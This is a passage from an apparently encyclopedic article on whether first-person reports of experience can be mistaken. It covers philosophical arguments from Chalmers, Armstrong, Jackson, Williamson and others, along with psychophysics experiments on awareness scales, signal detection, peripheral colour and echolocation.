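- **Ordinary reports.** Someone who says "I am in pain" usually applies a concept that she already had. It may be a relational concept, or it may be what he calls a standing concept, a pure concept that stays with her after the experience has gone. Standing concepts are coarser than direct ones, and experiments show that people find it hard to recognise an exact shade when they meet it again. For this reason Chalmers thinks that even Chisholm's noncomparative "it appears white to me" can be false.
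- **Denials.** A woman who believes that she is not having a certain experience has no such quality to take up into her belief. He thinks that such beliefs can be false.
- **Experiences that nobody attends to.** Most experiences come and go without the subject forming any concept of them. Some, such as fleeting or background ones, may be impossible to attend to in the right way.
- **Whether a belief is direct.** Nancy looks at a square whose left and right halves are slightly different shades of red. She does not notice the difference, and tries to think about "this exact shade". There are two shades, so her thought does not pick out either. She may form a concept of a shade in between, which she is not experiencing. Her belief is not a direct one, but if she knows some philosophy, she may well think that it is.

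Many of the reports an experimenter collects are denials. A volunteer asked whether she saw a faint flash will often say no, and even on Chalmers's account that answer is not guaranteed to be right.

### Whether the thesis is trivial

Direct beliefs are infallible by definition, as Chalmers admits. One could object that this is as trivial as saying that winning bets cannot lose. Chalmers replies that he is also claiming that people actually have such beliefs, which is not true by definition.

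The epistemologist John Pollock considered a similar view in 1986, the "Containment Thesis", on which experiences are constituents of the beliefs about them. According to Chalmers, he rejected it for two reasons. First, it does not make denials infallible, and Pollock thought that a proper infallibility thesis should. Second, people can have an experience without having the belief about it, so having the belief must also involve thinking about the experience, which Pollock thought made the thesis trivial. Chalmers accepts Pollock's point about denials and makes a weaker claim.

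He takes more seriously the charge that direct beliefs are trivial. Some beliefs are safe from error because they have almost no content. "I am here" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so a person learns almost nothing about her situation by thinking it. But Mary's belief that this quality is R would be false in any situation where she was not experiencing that quality, so it rules out most of the situations that, for all she knew beforehand, she might have been in. This seems a good answer to the charge.

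This does not answer the worry about usefulness, because the child who guesses that 91 is 7 times 13 also has an infallible belief but no authority. Infallibility would also be no help if we could recognise a direct belief only by checking that it was true. Chalmers suggests describing these beliefs by how a person forms them. She attends to her experience, tries to form a concept from what she is attending to, and succeeds in picking out a quality. If attempts fail only in cases like Nancy's, this description covers nearly all beliefs that feel direct. Chalmers does not claim to have settled the matter, and nothing else in his theory depends on the infallibility thesis.

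Much depends on how common cases like Nancy's are. She cannot tell by introspection that she has failed to pick out a quality, and people rarely look at a surface whose colour appears perfectly even. A defender could say that most people don't try to pick out an exact shade, and that a rougher thought, such as "this sort of red", would succeed where Nancy's fails, although it would also tell her less.

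Crispin Wright, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people are really using a concept only if error is possible. Chalmers's account can meet this condition. Mary can apply R wrongly, for example by believing that her sister is having the same experience when her sister is not. She is guaranteed to be correct only when she applies R to the experience that gave it its content. Wright also allows that "second-order" error would be enough, and Nancy makes roughly that sort of mistake when she takes her belief to be direct.

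### Saying it aloud

Clause 2 is about reports, so a belief that cannot be false helps only if the person who holds it can express it. Chalmers thinks that no public word expresses a direct concept. People learn words for sensations through things that others can observe, such as ripe tomatoes, injuries and behaviour. Mary could invent a word for the quality she is attending to, but other people could use it only to mean "whatever quality Mary has in mind". The closest she can come in ordinary English is "this quality is *this* quality", and a listener would not learn from that which quality she meant. If she says "it looks red", the listener learns something, but she has used a concept that she could be misapplying.

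Words about structure, such as "similar" and "different", may be an exception. Chalmers allows that they can perhaps express pure concepts without relying on tomatoes or other outside examples, so two people might mean the same by them even if their colour experiences were reversed. But the woman with the two patches would use these same words to report her mistaken comparison.

The safest useful thing Mary could tell an experimenter is that things seem some way to her at the moment. Chalmers thinks beliefs this general are only a short step from direct ones, since anyone who has the concept R can see that whatever it picks out is an experience. The step is an inference, so the general belief is well supported but not itself direct. Together with Niikawa's weak claim, this gives phenomenal realists a good reason to trust a sincere speaker on clause 1. Clause 2 covers much more, because it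 also lets Mary settle what colour the patch looked, whether the second patch matched it, and whether she saw a flash at all. Her answer to any of these questions could be wrong even if her direct beliefs never are.

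## Ways a report of how things seem can be wrong

Reports of how things seem could always be true even if nothing guarantees it. To show that people can be wrong about how things seem to them, philosophers have argued from the nature of beliefs and brains, and have described people who appear to have made this mistake.

### A belief and what it is about

In 1963 David Armstrong published a paper asking whether introspective knowledge is incorrigible, by which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he meant infallible. His best-known argument that it is not relies on a principle from David Hume: if two things are distinct, we can always conceive of one existing without the other. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, restates the argument in three steps:

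1. If two things share no parts, constituents or members, either could exist without the other.
2. A person's belief that she is having a certain experience shares no parts, constituents or members with that experience.
3. So she could have the belief without the experience, or the experience without the belief.

The wording about parts matters because a whole can depend on a part without being the same thing as that part. A pair of shoes, for example, could not exist without the left shoe.

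Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, concludes that nobody had yet given a decisive argument against infallibility. He objects to Hume's principle that distinct things can exist without each other. A husband is a different person from his wife, but a man cannot be a husband unless he has a wife. An object's colour is distinct from its extension, but nothing can be coloured without taking up space. Pain and the belief that one is in pain might similarly be distinct and still depend on each other.

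Barz answers that the dependence in the first example comes from how the thing is described. Prince Philip could have existed even if Elizabeth II had never been born. He would have been the same man, though not her husband. Similarly, we call a patch of skin sunburnt only if the sun caused the damage, but the skin could have been in the same condition without any sunshine. As for colour, a red patch of 2.54 square centimetres could have been the same red at a different size, so a colour needs some extension but not any particular one.

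To use this defence, Armstrong would have to give up part of his own theory, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. If a state counts as pain partly because it typically causes the belief that one is in pain, then "pain" is a description like "husband", and the argument fails. Barz suggests that "pain" instead names a particular feeling, whatever that feeling causes. Phenomenal realists already think of pain this way, and Barz points out that materialists can too.

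Barz does not defend step 2. He says the philosophers who reject it include Chalmers, Brie Gertler, and Horgan and Kriegel, who hold that some beliefs about an experience have the experience as a part. If so, such a belief cannot exist without the experience. This reply applies to Chalmers's direct beliefs, but not to ordinary ones such as "I have a stabbing pain in my knee", which use concepts the speaker already had. Armstrong's argument therefore appears to work against the beliefs that people usually report. It does not show how often those beliefs are false, because a belief that could in principle occur without the experience may hardly ever do so in a healthy brain.

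### What a brain can guarantee

Illusionists also argue from how brains carry information. A brain can register how loud a refrigerator is because the motor shakes the air, the air moves the eardrum, and nerves carry a signal to the brain. Presumably it registers its own states in a similar way, with one group of neurons responding to another and passing the result to those that control speech. Any physical link in such a chain can fail, for example if a stray particle of radiation hits it at the wrong moment, so no signal between parts of the brain is guaranteed to be right. The process that leads someone to say "I can't be wrong that I'm seeing orange" could therefore have produced the same words in error.

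This argument is very hard to reject if it is only about reports. It assumes only that speaking has physical causes, so it doesn't depend on any theory of what experience is. Even someone who thinks experiences are not physical has to explain how they affect speech.

A defender of infallibility can concede that reports may be wrong but hold that whatever is having the experience now has perfect access to it, even though it can't pass that access on to speech, to memory or to itself a moment later. The illusionist then asks how anyone could build a circuit with access to its own state that no stray particle could make wrong, and that also knew this about itself.

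The idea that a belief can contain an experience answers the first half of that question. The needle of a pressure gauge can misrepresent the steam in the boiler because the pipes and springs connecting the two can break. There is no such connection between the needle and its own position. Similarly, if a particle struck the brain and changed the experience, it would also change the belief that contains it. The illusionist may reply that being in a position hardly amounts to knowing that position, and the defender then has to say what more a direct belief involves.

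Barz describes a different answer, from David Lewis. Suppose part of what we mean by "believing that one is in pain" is that nobody believes this without being in pain. If the neural state that normally counts as this belief occurred without the neural state that normally counts as pain, then by definition it would not count as the belief. So beliefs about pain could be infallible even though nerves are unreliable. But this does little to support clause 2, because the woman with the misfiring nerves still says "I'm in pain", and neither she nor anyone listening can tell that she doesn't believe it.

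Nobody has a good answer to the second half of the argument from physical links. Chalmers's example of Nancy shows that a person can take a belief to be direct when it isn't, and a brain has no fault-free way of checking. But a person can be infallible without knowing it. The argument therefore counts heavily against infallible reports and against certainty, though it leaves open that some momentary beliefs cannot be false.

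Jackson argues that the infallibility thesis could survive a brain scan that seemed to reveal a false belief about pain. Suppose neuroscientists find that one brain state always accompanies the belief that one is in pain and that another always accompanies pain. They then find a patient with the first state but not the second. Jackson agrees that this could happen, but compares it with a brilliant and very cautious mathematician telling us that one claim is a theorem and another is not, when the first in fact implies the second. We would have strong evidence for something impossible, and should conclude that the mathematician had made a mistake. Similarly, a defender of infallibility can conclude that one of the two correlations has broken down. The comparison shows that the thesis is consistent with the scan, but is less help in deciding whether to believe the thesis. A proof could show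 us that one theorem implies another, but whether believing one is in pain implies being in pain is still in dispute.

### Ice taken for a hot poker

In 1967 the philosopher Don Locke described an initiation trick. The blindfolded victim hears and smells a poker heating and believes that somebody is about to brand him. Instead, somebody presses a piece of ice against his bare stomach, and he screams. Locke thought there was a reasonable case that the man mistakes a sensation of cold for one of heat. He will probably realise his mistake almost at once, but if he dies of fright first, he dies thinking that he feels intense heat.

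The first of Jackson's two replies is that ice need not feel cold. Dry ice can produce a burning sensation, and with enough theatrical preparation, ordinary ice might briefly do the same. The man would then be wrong about the poker but right about how it felt.

Jackson admits that this need not happen, and then supposes that the man feels only cold. The man believes that a red-hot poker is touching him, and that red-hot pokers cause painful heat. It follows from these beliefs that he is feeling painful heat. But people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and Jackson suggests that the man never draws this conclusion.

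That is plausible for someone who only screams, but less so if the man has time to say "it feels burning hot". Jackson would then have to hold either that the ice does feel hot to him or that he does not believe what he says, and the only reason to consider just these two explanations is that the thesis requires it. It is more natural to say that he feels cold and has misclassified the feeling. Chalmers can agree, since he says the same of the man who expects a burn and touches something cold. But if "seems" means "judges", the man has made no mistake, because the ice seemed hot to him as soon as he judged that it was.

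Locke also argued more generally that any description of an experience can be wrong, because describing is classifying and one can always put a thing in the wrong class. To call something blue, for example, is to class it with other blue things, such as the deep sea and the summer sky. R. A. Imlay added that classifying depends on memory, because to believe that a sensation has some quality, a person has to remember that there are other sensations like it, and she may misremember.

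Jackson objects that a person can believe she is having a sensation unlike any she has had before, so the belief cannot be about resemblance to particular earlier sensations. If it is only about resemblance to whatever else has the quality, it is a tautology and she cannot get it wrong. He accepts that someone looking at a blue after-image may be wrong that it is the colour of the deep sea, but she would be mistaken about the sea and could still be right that the after-image is blue. Similarly, she may pick the wrong panel as a match for a red after-image from a chart of numbered, barely distinguishable shades, but being a certain shade is different from matching a panel. He treats J. L. Austin's example of a taste that isn't quite right for pineapple in the same way, because the uncertainty is about how the taste compares with the tastes that pineapples usually cause.

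Each of these distinctions is fair, but together they leave the infallible belief with very little content. It is close to Chalmers's "it looks like *this*", and does not include the claim that the after-image is like the sea, that it matches panel six, or that anyone else would call it red. People who ask someone else how a thing looks nearly always want one of these comparisons.

### How many speckles

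Someone glances at a speckled hen. It looks to her as if it has many speckles, certainly more than ten, but she can't say whether it looks to have more than forty. If her experience is like a photograph, how the hen looks to her includes a definite number of speckles, say forty-three, even though she doesn't know the number. If she says that it looks to have fifty, she is wrong about how it looks.

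Jackson replies that the hen doesn't look to have any definite number of speckles. A newspaper can report that a large crowd attended a match without giving a number, and an appearance might likewise leave the number out. He gives a similar answer to A. J. Ayer, who imagined being asked which of two lines of roughly equal length looked longer to him. Ayer thought he might well be unsure, and that if he could be unsure, he could presumably decide wrongly. Jackson says Ayer has assumed that either one line must look longer or the two must look equal. Perhaps neither is so, and Ayer hesitates because the appearance itself is indeterminate.

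This explains well why people hesitate, but those who answer without hesitating can still be wrong. Suppose the woman says firmly that the hen looks to have exactly forty speckles. If its look includes no number, she is wrong. So her answer can be false on either view of experience. To avoid this, a defender of infallibility would have to say that her confidence gave the look a number, or that she did not believe her own answer. The same problem arises if somebody makes Ayer choose between "the upper looks longer", "the lower looks longer" and "they look the same", since the appearance may fit none of the three.

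"It looks to have a lot of speckles" is true on both views. Schwitzgebel's visitor to Noo-Na avoided error in the same way when he reported only that there were flowers on the island.

### Feeling cold on a warming morning

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against the idea that we can always know our own experiences. He called a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is in it. Luminosity is a little weaker than self-intimation, because she may have to consider the question before she knows the answer. Feeling cold seems as likely as any condition to be luminous.

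Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out his argument with a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, thinking hard all morning about whether she feels cold. To put numbers on it, let her room warm from 0 to 30 °C in 300 steps of 0.1 °C, and suppose that how warm she feels depends only on the temperature. The argument uses four assumptions:

1. *Start*: at 0 °C she feels cold.
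2. *End*: at 30 °C she does not feel cold.
3. *Luminosity*: if she feels cold at some step, she knows at that step that she does.
4. *Margin for error*: if she knows at some step that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next step.

She feels cold at 0 °C, so by Luminosity she knows it, and by Margin for error she feels cold at 0.1 °C. By Luminosity she knows that too, so she feels cold at 0.2 °C. After 300 rounds of this reasoning, she feels cold at 30 °C, which contradicts End. Start and End are part of the story, so either Luminosity or Margin for error is false, and Williamson rejects Luminosity.

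Suppose 17.0 °C is the last step at which she feels cold. If she knew at 17.0 °C that she felt cold, then by Margin for error she would also feel cold at 17.1 °C, and she doesn't. So at 17.0 °C she feels cold without knowing it, however carefully she attends.

The argument looks suspiciously like the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Luminosity and Margin for error together imply that if she feels cold at one step, she feels cold at the next. Williamson therefore needs an independent reason for Margin for error, and his reason is that knowledge has to be safe from error. Srinivasan gives the example of a man who looks out of his window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen that shows rain. He does not know that it is raining, because he would have believed it even if the rain had just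 stopped. Similarly, if the woman would still believe at 17.1 °C that she felt cold, her belief at 17.0 °C is true partly by luck.

#### Replies to Williamson

Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, argues that Williamson uses the wrong safety rule and that the right one might not conflict with luminosity. Margin for error would follow if knowing that she feels cold required the woman to feel cold in every very similar case. That rule is too strict, because people can know that a leaf is green even if it might easily have been brown, provided that they would then not have believed it was green. A better rule forbids only false belief in very similar cases. The woman satisfies it if she stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the step where she stops feeling cold. Weatherson suggests that the same brain state might be both the feeling and the belief, in which case they would have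 to end together.

Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, thinks a much weaker connection is enough, namely that someone who has considered the matter as well as she can believes that she feels cold only if she does. Williamson cannot simply assume there is no such connection, since accepting one is usually why people think feelings are luminous. Berker agrees that the argument works for judgements about the temperature around us. If the woman's belief that the room was colder than 17 °C ended exactly when the room reached 17 °C, that would be a fluke, given how inexact our senses are. But someone who thinks that feeling cold and believing it are connected by their nature would not consider a perfect match between them a fluke.

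Philosophers disagree about how far a person's beliefs about his experience can depart from the experience itself. Ernest Sosa imagined a man whose beliefs fit together but, because of a group of demons, have nothing to do with his experience. He believes that he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that there is a black cube of coal in front of him when his visual experience is of a white snowball. Berker thinks that no such man is possible, but concedes that even if a complete mismatch is impossible, it does not follow that a careful person can never make a single mistake. Srinivasan finds extreme mismatches easier to imagine. Long psychological priming, or a philosophical theory that taught someone to distrust her own judgement, might lead her to believe that she felt cold when she felt extremely hot.

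#### Srinivasan's defence

Srinivasan defends Margin for error twice, first by assuming that no such connection exists. On that assumption, the woman's earlier belief that she feels cold can be unsafe even if she happens to stop believing it at 17.1 °C, because safety also depends on what she could easily have believed. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles will be disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. So on some very similar morning, the woman would still have believed at 17.1 °C that she felt cold.

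The other defence allows for a connection and, following Williamson, uses degrees of confidence. Suppose a person believes something when she is at least 80% confident of it. At 17.0 °C the woman is 80.1% confident that she feels cold, and at 17.1 °C she is 79.9% confident. She stops believing it just when the feeling stops, as Berker wants, but at 17.1 °C she is almost as confident of something that is no longer true. Williamson holds that this prevents her from knowing at 17.0 °C that she feels cold.

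Berker thinks this is far too strict. He invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon, and imagines someone whose felt cold falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, while her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion. She stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, so Berker says it is "daft" to call her unreliable.

Srinivasan replies that confidence exactly proportional to how full a glass is would not be very good. Henry watches a glass fill, and his confidence that it is at least half full always matches how full it is. When it is a fifth full, anyone can see that it is less than half full, but Henry is still 20% confident that it is at least half full. Henrietta, a much better judge, watches a glass empty. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, and reaches the 80% she needs for belief exactly when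 it is half empty. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is 79% confident of a falsehood, and if she had to make several decisions that depended on it, she would sometimes act as if it were true. Srinivasan thinks this undermines her claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty. Only someone whose confidence jumped at the boundary would always know, and physical systems rarely change that abruptly.

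Berker anticipated part of this with the example of a warning light that turns red when a room passes a certain temperature. No real light changes colour instantaneously, but we still call such lights reliable. Srinivasan answers that the rule does not require perfection, since even Henry knows some of the time. They disagree less than it may appear, because under a rule like hers the woman can still know that she feels cold at almost every step up to about 17 °C.

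Other critics have objected to the argument's use of confidence. Schwarz (2006) argues that someone who feels slightly chilly is sure that she feels cold on one way of making "cold" precise and sure that she doesn't on another, rather than half confident that she feels cold. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, holds that no version of the argument, including Srinivasan's, has yet succeeded.

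Even if Williamson is right, he has not described a false report, because at 17.0 °C the woman believes that she feels cold, and she does. Srinivasan's defence in terms of confidence is meant to work even if beliefs about feeling cold are never false, so an infallible belief might still fall short of knowledge. Berker adds that the woman could be justified in believing that she feels cold without knowing it. Even a false belief can be justified, as when someone thinks his book is on the desk where he left it, unaware that a thief has taken it. The argument is therefore only a small problem for an experimenter who wants good evidence about how the woman feels. It is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a missing report as proof of a missing feeling. If the woman says at 17.0 °C that she can't tell whether she feels cold, it does not follow that she doesn't.

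### Where the errors come in

To report an appearance, a person has to attend to it, classify it, remember it at least briefly and put it into words. It helps to know at which step a mistake occurred, because defenses of infallibility cover some steps better than others.

Failures of attention mostly produce reports that are too detailed. The woman who says the hen looks to have forty speckles has not attended to forty speckles, and Nancy has not noticed that her square has two shades of red. Failures of attention also produce some denials. A person who says she felt nothing may be right, or may not have attended to what she felt.

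The man with ice on his stomach misclassifies his sensation. He attends to it, perhaps very closely, but applies the wrong concept because he expects a burn. The woman who is warming up also has trouble classifying how she feels at 17 °C. She may be fully aware of the feeling and still be unable to tell whether it counts as cold.

Jackson quotes an argument of Armstrong's about memory. Everyone agrees that "I was in pain a few seconds ago" could in principle be false. Armstrong argued that error is still possible when the pain was only a fraction of a second ago, and asked how so short a time could make the difference between an error that never in fact happens and one that is logically impossible. Jackson sees no difficulty in this. He is certain only from experience that his table did not become brown in the last millionth of a second, but he is certain as a matter of logic that it is not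 both brown and not brown now. His reply is a good defence of beliefs about the present moment, but not of reports, because reports take time to make.

J. H. Chandler argued that words add another risk, because a person who describes a sensation with an established word has to remember its meaning and may get it wrong. Jackson points out that a Frenchman who knows no English can believe that he is in pain without believing anything about the English word "pain", so a mistake about the word need not be a mistake about the sensation. But a report that uses the wrong word can still be false, even if the person's belief about the sensation is true. Mistakes of wording are at least easy to correct. Once the learner who mixed up "itch" and "tickle" is told the difference, he will take back the word and say that his arm felt the same all along.

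## Measuring how things seem in experiments

In vision experiments, a stimulus typically flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and volunteers press a key rather than describe it in their own words. Key presses leave little room for slips of the tongue, and volunteers respond before they have time to forget much, so laboratory reports should fit clause 2 better than ordinary talk does. But volunteers have to decide how much of an appearance is enough for a "yes", which clause 2 doesn't specify.

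### What volunteers press

The simplest method is yes/no detection. The experimenter shows a faint shape on some trials and nothing on others, and the volunteer answers "seen" or "not seen". The experimenter knows what was on the screen, so he can mark her answers right or wrong, but only as reports about the screen. If she says "seen" after a blank trial, she may still be right that she seemed to see something.

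With only two buttons, participants also have to put every experience into one of two classes. *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008) describes an attempt to avoid this. Researchers showed healthy volunteers triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and let them choose their own way of rating how clear each one was. All of them wanted more than two points, and most settled on much the same four. These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS), which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard published in 2004. Its points are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". The researchers then gave the scale to GR, a blindsight patient who reported no visual experience in the upper right part of the visual field, and concluded that GR had degraded conscious vision there. So whether a patient counts as having visual experience under clause 2 can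 depend on how many answers the experimenter offers.

The wording of the four points is also a problem. As *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* quotes the original, a brief glimpse is "a feeling that something has been shown", without any content. That could mean a faint felt appearance or a mere hunch. Block's imagined superblindsight patient, who denies seeing the line but finds that he knows it is there, could sincerely choose this point. The description of the top point includes having no doubt about one's answer, which concerns confidence rather than how clear the thing looked. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) also criticises later studies that use a single rating for the whole stimulus, whereas Ramsøy and Overgaard took separate ratings for colour, shape and position. A volunteer who clearly saw something red but has no idea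 of its shape can't express that in one number.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how many points a scale should have. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a 2024 review, describes scales with three, four, seven and 21 points. Some experiments suggest that a stimulus jumps from unseen to seen, and others that it emerges through intermediate stages. Someone who reads clause 2 strictly can't ask which scale is best, because the volunteer's report on whichever scale she is given settles how things seemed to her.

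Confidence ratings avoid questions about experience. The volunteer first makes a judgment, such as whether some stripes tilted left or right, and then says how sure she is. The experimenter can check whether she is surer when she is right. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, and it is still hard to score. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compares 17 measures of it and finds none that is best on every criterion.

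Being sure of an answer is also different from seeing something clearly. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* (2016) describes a man who reports seeing no colours after brain damage, but who discriminates them well and is more confident when he is more accurate. Researchers who measured awareness by confidence would conclude that he was aware of colours, though he says he is not. Some researchers suspect that he has a remnant of colour experience, but his confidence ratings can't show whether he does.

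### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse yes/no answers. It assumes that each trial gives the volunteer some internal evidence that a stimulus was there. Blank trials give some too, because the nervous system is noisy. Suppose the evidence on blank trials follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a stimulus adds 1 unit. The volunteer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages with and without a stimulus, measured in standard deviations, so here d′ = 1. She says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called her criterion.

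A neutral criterion lies halfway between the two averages, at 0.5. The evidence exceeds it on about 69% of trials with a stimulus and about 31% of blank trials. Raising the criterion by one unit moves it to 1.5.

| Criterion | "Seen" with a stimulus | "Seen" without one | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 1 |

An experimenter can work out d′ from the two percentages alone. In a bell curve, 31% of cases lie more than 0.5 standard deviations above the average and 7% lie more than 1.5 above it. The difference between 0.5 and 1.5 is d′, which is 1, as before. The volunteer is just as good at telling stimuli from blanks, but she says "seen" much less often.

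She may have become warier, or she may have kept her criterion at 0.5 while every trial, blank or not, gave her one unit less evidence than before. If she is tired, for example, both the shapes and the flickers she used to notice on blank trials might look fainter. The averages would then be −1 and 0, and she would again say "seen" on 31% of trials with a stimulus and 7% of those without. Her answers depend only on where the criterion lies relative to the two curves, so no number of trials will show whether the criterion or the curves moved.

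Clause 2 in its strict form rules out the first explanation. Under that clause, because she reported seeing something on fewer trials, something seemed visible to her on fewer trials. If "seems" means "judges", that conclusion is true on either explanation. If it means that she had a phenomenal presentation, the conclusion is true only if her experiences became fainter, and we have no reason from these figures to think they did.

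The data do rule out some explanations. If the only change had been that the shapes became one unit fainter, she would have said "seen" on 31% of both kinds of trial, and d′ would have dropped to zero. This is why many experimenters prefer sensitivity. But sensitivity doesn't show what she experienced either, since blindsight patients can discriminate stimuli they say they can't see.

### Penalties for misses and false alarms

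Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, deliberately shifted people's criteria. Sixteen volunteers watched a rapid stream of patterns made of short lines and pressed a button whenever they saw a square, which appeared for 40 milliseconds. An unpleasant tone and a three-cent fine followed each miss in some blocks, and a tone and a ten-cent fine followed each false alarm in others. Sensitivity was similar in both conditions (2.12 and 2.39), but the criterion, measured from the neutral point, moved from −0.30 when misses were penalized to 0.73 when false alarms were. A volunteer with these average values would report about 91% of the squares in the first condition and 68% in the second.

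In a second experiment, 26 volunteers used the PAS and were told to keep rating what they actually experienced, whatever the feedback. Sensitivity again changed little, from 1.29 to 1.59, while the criterion moved from −0.59 to 0.60. Someone with those averages would report at least a glimpse on about 48% of blank trials when misses were costly, but on only 8% when false alarms were. The one-cent fine is far more likely to have changed what people were willing to call a glimpse than to have made blank patterns look as if they contained a square six times as often, which is what clause 2 implies. Roughly two thirds of the researchers who answered a survey question about such payoffs at a consciousness conference said they did not think the shifts involve changes in what people consciously perceive.

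In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) defend the scale. They never claimed that it was free of criterion effects, and they think punishment could distort almost any psychological test. For example, if experimenters fined people for describing themselves as extraverts, fewer people would score as extraverts on a personality test. They also object to the instruction to press 0 only when "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, because it invites people to rate their confidence.

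The objection to the instruction is fair, and the fines were artificial. But in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) answer that criteria also shift without punishment, such as when targets become more common. They cite evidence that such shifts leave experience unchanged. In one of the studies they cite, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues (2023) used the two-lines illusion, a payoff scheme and a change in how often each kind of stimulus appeared. All three changed people's decisions about length, but when people were asked to reproduce the length they had just seen, only the illusion changed the reproductions.

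This is the best available answer to the worked example, because it supplies information that yes/no answers leave out. A reproduction is still a report, and a sceptic could say that people corrected for the payoff when making it. But the illusion and the payoff had shifted their decisions in the same way, and it would be odd if people corrected for only one. A researcher who uses this evidence is correcting one kind of report with another, and so no longer lets each report settle how things seem.

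### Colour at the edge of vision

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested the common impression that the whole visual field is full of colour. They had 160 people look around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal and a street dance, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Each person explored four unaltered scenes for 20 seconds each. In the fifth, after 7 seconds, the colour began to fade everywhere except in a circle that stayed centred on the person's gaze. The fading took 5 seconds, and everything outside the circle stayed grey for the remaining 8.

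Afterwards, the experimenters asked four increasingly pointed questions, from whether the person had noticed anything strange to whether there had been anything different about the colours. They then showed the effect again and explained it. They counted people as unaware only if they had answered no to every question and confirmed that they had missed the change. They tested 40 people with each size of circle.

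| Radius of the coloured circle | Did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10 degrees is about 20 centimetres across at arm's length and covers less than 5% of the visual field. Everyone could easily see the grey edges once they knew about them, so the eye's limited colour vision away from the centre does not explain the result. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the trick and still could not reliably detect a loss of colour beyond about 37.5 degrees.

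Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a rich, colourful visual world is largely incorrect. But it is not clear that anyone in the headset was wrong about how things seemed. The edges may have kept looking coloured because the brain filled them in with colours it had registered a few seconds earlier. In that case, the people who noticed no change were right about how the scene looked and wrong only about what the headset was showing. Or the edges may have looked grey, and people did not attend to this or forgot it before the first question, so their denials were false. Or the edges may never have looked any particular colour, much as Jackson thought a speckled hen need not look to have any particular number of speckles. In that case, people were right that nothing had changed in how the scene looked, but anyone who had believed their whole view was vividly coloured was wrong.

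Cohen and colleagues accept that a design like theirs may be unable in principle to separate blindness from forgetting or from awareness that people can't access. They favour a failure of awareness, since it would be surprising if people saw the colour vanish from over 95% of their visual world and immediately forgot it. They also cite computer-based experiments designed to distinguish blindness from forgetting, which supported blindness. That makes forgetting less likely, but does not rule out filling in. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review from 2026, still leaves open whether the brain fills in the edges of vision all the time or only when they matter for what a person is doing. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) investigate whether memory helps explain why peripheral vision feels rich,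 and conclude that it makes people more aware of colour there.

People may also judge what they see in a single glance more accurately than they judge their vision in general. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) had people judge how varied a set of colours was when it lay away from the centre of their gaze and they were paying it little attention. Participants did worse than usual, but their confidence was still a good guide to their accuracy.

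### Hearing a silent wall

If you close your eyes and walk slowly towards a wall, repeating "hello", you can probably stop just before you reach it, because the sound of your voice changes as it reflects off the wall. Schwitzgebel and Gordon describe experiments on this ability in *Human Echolocation*. In 1944 Michael Supa and colleagues had blind and sighted people walk towards a large board, signal when they first detected it and then get as close as they could without touching it. The blind volunteers detected it from several feet away, and after about thirty trials the sighted volunteers were just as accurate. They did worse in socks, which muffled their footsteps, and worse again with plugged ears. When the experimenters played noise into their ears, every volunteer bumped into the board on every trial.

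One of the two blind volunteers in this study believed that he was guided by sensations in his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He gave up this belief only after a long series of trials and several collisions. The ability to sense obstacles was known as "facial vision" because many blind people used to believe something similar. But people avoided obstacles well with their faces covered and their ears free, and badly with their faces bare and their ears stopped.

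The volunteer was wrong about how he detected the board, but he may have been right about how it felt. Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000), in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, argued that people are often grossly mistaken about their experience of echolocation. At the time, they thought it unlikely that anybody feels echoes as pressure on the face, but they later became less sure. In a 1986 study, many people who knew that they were using their hearing still reported the pressure, and Gordon came to think that he sometimes feels it himself. If the volunteer's brain turned echoes into a felt pressure, he reported the feeling correctly and was wrong only about what caused it.

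Schwitzgebel and Gordon also consider the many sighted people who deny that they can hear silent objects. One might object that these people know perfectly well what their experience is like but don't call it echolocation, just as someone might deny hearing differences in overtones while knowing exactly how a flute and a trumpet differ in sound. Schwitzgebel and Gordon reply that this person would not be surprised to find that he can tell a flute from a trumpet, whereas most people are surprised that they can hear whether a hand is close to their mouth.

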